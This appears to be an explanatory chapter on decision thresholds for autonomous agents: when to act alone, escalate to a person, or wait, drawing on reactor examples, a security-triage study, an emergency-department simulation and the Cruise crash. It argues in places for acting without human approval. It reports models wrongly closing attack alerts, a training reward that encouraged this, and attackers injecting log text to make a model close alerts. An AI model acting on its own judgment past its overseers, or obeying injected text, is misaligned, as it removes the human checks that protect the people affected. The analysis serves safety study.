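Suppose a needless shutdown of a reactor costs $200,000 and a justified one prevents a loss of $50 million. The agent should then shut the reactor down whenever the probability of a real fault exceeds about 0.4%. Even if 99% of a detector's alarms were false, an alarm would justify a shutdown, because a 1% chance of a real fault is above that threshold.

At the threshold, needless shutdowns cost as much as the explosions they prevent. If the reactor would otherwise explode once in ten years, the average loss is $5 million a year, which is also the cost of 25 needless shutdowns a year. A plant manager might still be right to refuse that many, because the figure of $200,000 per shutdown may leave out some costs. Restarting a plant is dangerous, customers may find other suppliers, and operators may switch off an agent that keeps stopping production. If these effects raise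 C_f to $2 million, the threshold rises to 3.8%.

C_m includes only the loss that the action prevents. If a shutdown would stop the accident only half the time, C_m falls to $25 million and the threshold doubles to 0.8%. If the agent detects a leak only after the tank has emptied, C_m is zero and a shutdown is not justified.

### Asking a person first

The agent can also escalate the case. Let h be the cost of the person's time and q the chance that a real anomaly does its damage before the person responds. If the person always decides correctly, the average costs are:

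| Option | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Act now | (1 − p)·C_f |
| Escalate | h + p·q·C_m |
| Do nothing | p·C_m |

Escalating is better than doing nothing when p is above h / ((1 − q)·C_m). Acting at once is better than escalating when p is above (C_f − h) / (C_f + q·C_m). With h at $500 and the other costs as before, the thresholds are:

| Chance that the damage comes before the answer (q) | Escalate above | Act without waiting above |
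|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001% | 99.75% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 0.002% | 0.8% |
| 100% | never | 0.4% |

Delay changes the answer more than anything else in the table. Suppose the explosion is equally likely at every moment after the alarm and would come after five hours on average. Then q is 1% if an engineer answers within three minutes and about 10% if it takes half an hour. If the probability of a real failure is 10%, the agent should call the engineer during the day, but shut the reactor down itself at night if the engineer has to drive in.

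The 0.001% threshold for escalating is unrealistically low, because people would investigate up to 100,000 cases for each real failure and would soon stop investigating properly. The cost h should therefore include the attention that each case takes away from the others.

People also make mistakes. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment missed 30% of cancers when cancer was rare, and analysts in the phishing trial often accepted a wrong verdict from the agent. If the engineer dismissed 30% of real failures, the chance of losing the reactor after escalating would rise from 1% to about 31%, and the threshold for acting alone would fall from 28.5% to 1.3%. An engineer who has just received an alarm is probably more alert than a radiologist reading routine scans, so 30% may be too high. But even a small error rate strengthens the case for acting without approval.

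Waiting for another reading is worthwhile only if the reading could change the decision. Suppose nobody is available to help, the probability of a failure is 5%, and the threshold for shutting the reactor down is 0.4%. A reassuring reading that is ten times as likely in normal operation as during a failure would lower the probability only to 0.5%, so the agent would still have to shut the reactor down.

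### When the probability is wrong

These thresholds assume that the agent's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 2% of the cases it rates at 2% turn out to be real. Raw detector scores often aren't calibrated. For the detector trained on balanced data in the earlier example, a score of 0.9 corresponded to a probability of only 0.09% at a base rate of one in 10,000. That is below even the 0.4% threshold for a shutdown, which would require a score above 0.976.

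Overestimating and underestimating the probability are both expensive. If the true probability is 0.1% and the agent estimates 1%, it shuts the reactor down, which costs about $150,000 more on average than doing nothing. If the true probability is 1% and the agent estimates 0.1%, it does nothing, which costs about $300,000 more on average than a shutdown.

Engineers can't easily check probabilities this small. By the rule of three, they would have to follow up 750 similar alarms without finding a real failure to be confident that the probability is below 0.4%. The estimate of p may be little more than a guess, so it makes sense to prefer actions that do limited harm if it is wrong.

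### What people can undo

| | Tripping a plant | Isolating a server | Changing a drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo it? | Yes, but a restart may take days | Usually within minutes | Not for a dose already in the body |
| How far do the effects reach? | The whole unit and the plants it supplies | Everyone who uses the server | One patient |
| Is there a safe state? | Usually, if the reactor can cool and release its pressure | Usually, unless the server controls equipment or patient care | No, because the illness continues |

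An action that people can quickly reverse has a lower C_f, so the agent can take it on weaker evidence. If needlessly isolating a laptop costs $200 and a justified isolation prevents a $1 million breach, the threshold is 0.02%. With drugs, the harm from a needless action varies widely. An infusion pump may use the same command to stop a sedative and to stop a drug that supports blood pressure, but stopping the blood pressure drug could kill a patient in shock within minutes.

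Often the best immediate action is one that makes it safer to wait. Suppose the probability of a real failure is 2%, and half of real failures would destroy the reactor before an engineer could respond. On average, shutting down costs $196,000 and calling the engineer costs $500,500. If the agent can reduce the feed for $5,000, and this cuts the chance that a real failure destroys the reactor during the wait from 50% to 1%, then reducing the feed and calling the engineer costs an average of only $15,500. The drone described earlier did something similar when its planner slowed it down to keep every landing site within reach.

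The number of computers an agent can act on matters because it can repeat the same mistake very quickly. If it wrongly isolates one laptop, one employee loses an hour. But if a software update makes 5,000 laptops look infected, the agent could isolate them all, and each decision would seem justified on its own. The faulty CrowdStrike update showed how much damage security software can do when it fails on many computers at once. A company can limit the harm by requiring approval once the agent has isolated, say, five computers in an hour. This limit also makes it harder for an intruder to shut down the company by faking signs of infection. However, it will make the agent too slow to contain malware that really does spread to 5,000 laptops.

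### Containing an attack and closing an alert

A security agent may be authorized to isolate a computer and to close an alert, which nobody may look at again. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested both actions in a simulated company of 200 people, using systems modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. The single-author study is dated November 2026 and has not been peer reviewed.

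In the main test of alert triage, ordinary software combined weak signals into alerts and detected 39 of 73 attacks. Two of Google's Gemini models then reviewed the alerts. Each cut false alarms by about 90%, from 33 a day to about three. But one model closed every alert on 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%) and the other did so on 17 (44%), which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue. The agents on ALERT-BENCH also closed alerts on many real attacks.

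Canale then simulated a policy that responded automatically based on the model's classifications. The policy isolated the affected account or computer when the model classified an alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence. It closed alerts classified as harmless and passed the rest to a person.

| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
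| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews by a person each day | 76 | 6 |

The automatic policy was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks. It probably contained fewer mostly because it could close alerts, which helps an intruder in a way that isolating a computer early does not. The study did not test a policy that isolated computers automatically but never closed an alert. Such a policy might keep much of the speed and contain more attacks, but it would leave people with far more than six reviews a day. The gain in speed is also uncertain, since the 17 attacks may have been the easiest to recognise.

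Of the 16 automatic actions each day, two interrupted harmless activity, such as an engineer dealing with an outage. That is a good record, but the simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day. If a real company had one attack a month and the agent still made two mistakes a day, there would be about 60 needless isolations for each justified one. By the cost rule, the isolations would be worthwhile if the average attack cost more than 60 needless isolations. That seems plausible for ordinary laptops, but less so when the agent isolates an engineer who is repairing an outage.

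Developers can also set a bad threshold by accident when they train an agent. Canale trained a small language model on labelled alerts and then with reinforcement learning. The model earned one point for closing a false alarm and nothing for sending it to an analyst. For a real attack, it lost one point for closing the alert and earned half a point for sending it on. If the probability of an attack is p, closing earns 1 − 2p on average and sending earns 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 40%, a threshold few companies would knowingly choose.

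Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts for attacks of types left out of its training. After reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% in six training runs. A second pass through the labelled examples, without reinforcement learning, lowered the rate to 13%. The reward is a plausible cause of the increase, but Canale could not confirm this. Multiplying the penalty for closing an attack alert by five reduced wrongful closures in one run and slightly increased them in another.

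The trained models also stated 90% confidence in every answer, so their confidence was useless for deciding when to act. The Gemini models did somewhat better. Canale measured their confidence with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower is better, and the models scored 0.25 and 0.18, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

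For the complete system, Canale limited in advance what the model could decide. Fixed rules sent rare, severe signals and high-risk alerts straight to analysts. The model could close the remaining alerts only if it was at least 90% confident. In three simulated periods, this system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those would have reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without dismissing any of the other 25 attacks.

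Losing none of the 25 attacks is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 11%, and Gemini did lose four attacks in three new periods. It was also still unreliable at judging alerts. In the original periods, it closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had also raised another alert that stayed open. The fixed rules and duplicate alerts therefore provided the protection. When one of the small trained models replaced Gemini, it lost 15 of the 25 attacks because its confidence was always 90%, which met the limit.

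Fixed rules also have the advantage that an intruder cannot influence them with a plausible explanation. In the simulation, attackers sometimes got a model to close an alert by writing one into the logs. But the complete system detected only 17% of attacks of types its designers had held back while tuning the rules, compared with 88% of familiar attacks.

### A correct diagnosis with incomplete treatment

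The cost rule also assumes that once an agent decides to act, it will do so promptly and completely. *Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption in a simulated emergency department with four beds, six nurses and one physician. The agent has to look after all the patients at once during a six-hour shift, while new patients arrive, conditions change and test results come back after a delay.

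The standard agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, handled 120 patients over ten shifts. A language model graded its work from 1 to 5, and the agent averaged 4.39 for diagnosis, 3.34 for timeliness and 2.94 for critical actions. These scales measure different things, so a lower score does not necessarily mean worse performance. However, 19% of the patients whom the agent diagnosed correctly received no treatment specific to their disease.

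One patient had atrial flutter, an abnormal heart rhythm, with a dangerously fast pulse. The agent recognised the flutter and ordered fluids and heparin, which prevents blood clots, but nothing to slow the heart. The patient's heart rate rose from 135 to 153 beats per minute, and the patient's blood oxygen fell from 95% to 86%.

The agent became less thorough as the shift went on. In the first two hours, it discharged or admitted 16% of patients after ordering at most one treatment. In the last two hours, this rose to 57%, although its instructions were to treat patients first. A hospital that tested the agent on one patient at a time would not find this problem.

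Yuan and colleagues then added an operating manual that another agent revised after reviewing completed shifts, a library of treatment guidelines, and separate helper agents for choosing the next patient, diagnosing, and checking for missing treatments. With this system, called Asclepius, the share in the last two hours was only 12%. The score for critical actions rose to 3.67 and the score for timeliness to 3.79, while the score for diagnosis stayed the same. On the 48 patients from shifts not used to revise the manual, the gain in critical actions was similar, but the gain in timeliness could have been due to chance.

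The helpers did better when they could order treatments directly, scoring 3.67 for critical actions compared with 3.41 when they could only advise the main agent. This was partly because some orders went wrong when the main agent reworded them. No person took part in either version, but the result suggests that an approval step can lose details as well as add delay.

All of this evidence comes from a simulation in which a language model generates the patients' physiology and other models grade the treatment. Four more models also gave Asclepius higher scores than the standard agent, but no doctors checked the grades, and each version of the agent worked each shift only once. The results don't show how safely an agent would treat real patients, but they are a reason to test whether agents finish a treatment before giving them authority to start one.

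### The Cruise collision

Acting quickly can be worse than doing nothing if the diagnosis is wrong. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent.

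The taxi began braking just before it hit the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). It ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

According to Exponent, the taxi moved because its software wrongly identified a side collision. The software used the object's last tracked position to locate the impact, but the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg just before the collision. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. After a side collision, the taxi was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a labelling error in its map prevented the software from recognising this.

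The taxi had other evidence that something was wrong. A side camera recorded the woman's legs the whole time, and a wheel began to spin because her body resisted the car's movement. The software eventually detected that the wheels were turning unevenly and stopped the car. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed their approval to move again, because its recent data indicated that it had probably hit a person and then lost track of her. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate.

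Stopping in the lane to wait for approval would have done little harm. If blocking a lane for a minute costs $100 and dragging a person costs the equivalent of $10 million, pulling over makes sense only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below one in 100,000. The software decided to pull over based on a single estimate of where the impact had occurred. An agent that considers the possible diagnoses together can choose an action that would do little harm whichever one is correct.

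Engineers call the intended result of such a pullover a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the term refers to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the minimum. Staying still isn't always safe, for example on a railway crossing. The safe state depends on the circumstances, so an agent that has misunderstood them may choose the wrong one.

The investigation was not fully independent. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and the published engineering analysis has passages blacked out. But its account of the second movement is unfavourable to Cruise, which makes that part easier to believe. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 over the pullover behaviour.

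### Safety systems outside the agent's control

Chemical plants deal with many of their fastest dangers without waiting for a person or an agent. A *safety instrumented system* shuts the process down when the pressure or temperature passes a fixed limit. Its sensors, controller and valves are separate from the equipment that runs the plant day to day. Engineers set the limit in advance, allowing for how quickly the process can get out of control and how long the valves take to close.

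The safety system must be separate from the ordinary controls because a fault in a shared part can disable both. Suppose the ordinary controls let a reactor overheat once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 100. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. But if one overheating in ten comes from a faulty thermometer that both systems use, the safety system cannot respond in those cases, and an accident happens about once in 92 years.

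A reliable safety system also gives the agent more time. Suppose that, in the opening example, it would stop 99% of the explosions with a shutdown that costs the same as the agent's. The agent's own shutdown then matters only in the remaining 1% of cases, so C_m falls from $50 million to $500,000. The threshold for acting rises from 0.4% to 29%, and the agent can usually ask an engineer before acting.

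This works only if the agent can't change the limits, switch the safety system off or interfere with its sensors. Like the shields used in training, the system can also miss a hazard that its designers didn't foresee. Intruders can attack it too, as they did with the Triton malware at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the use of AI in computer systems that control physical processes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with other American agencies and agencies in six other countries. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models may be unreliable and can invent information.

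The advice still allows some machine learning on the factory floor. CISA and its partners describe small predictive models that run on local controllers, detect anomalies or help keep equipment in a known safe state. They place language models mainly in business systems, where the models can work on data exported from the plant. They also recommend checking whether an established technology would meet the need before adding AI, and training staff to verify the AI's output with other instruments or their own senses.

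CISA and its partners warn that false alarms can distract operators and cause unnecessary downtime or even safety incidents. In their fictional example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, one requirement is that false alarms are rare and that alarms give staff enough context to act. Because staff have a month's notice, the system doesn't need to stop the generator itself.

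This caution makes sense for plants with independent protection, where an agent gains little by acting alone. The case for automatic action is stronger when an office laptop starts encrypting shared files at three in the morning. Isolating the laptop needlessly would waste an hour of its owner's time, whereas the files may be gone by the time an analyst wakes up and logs in.
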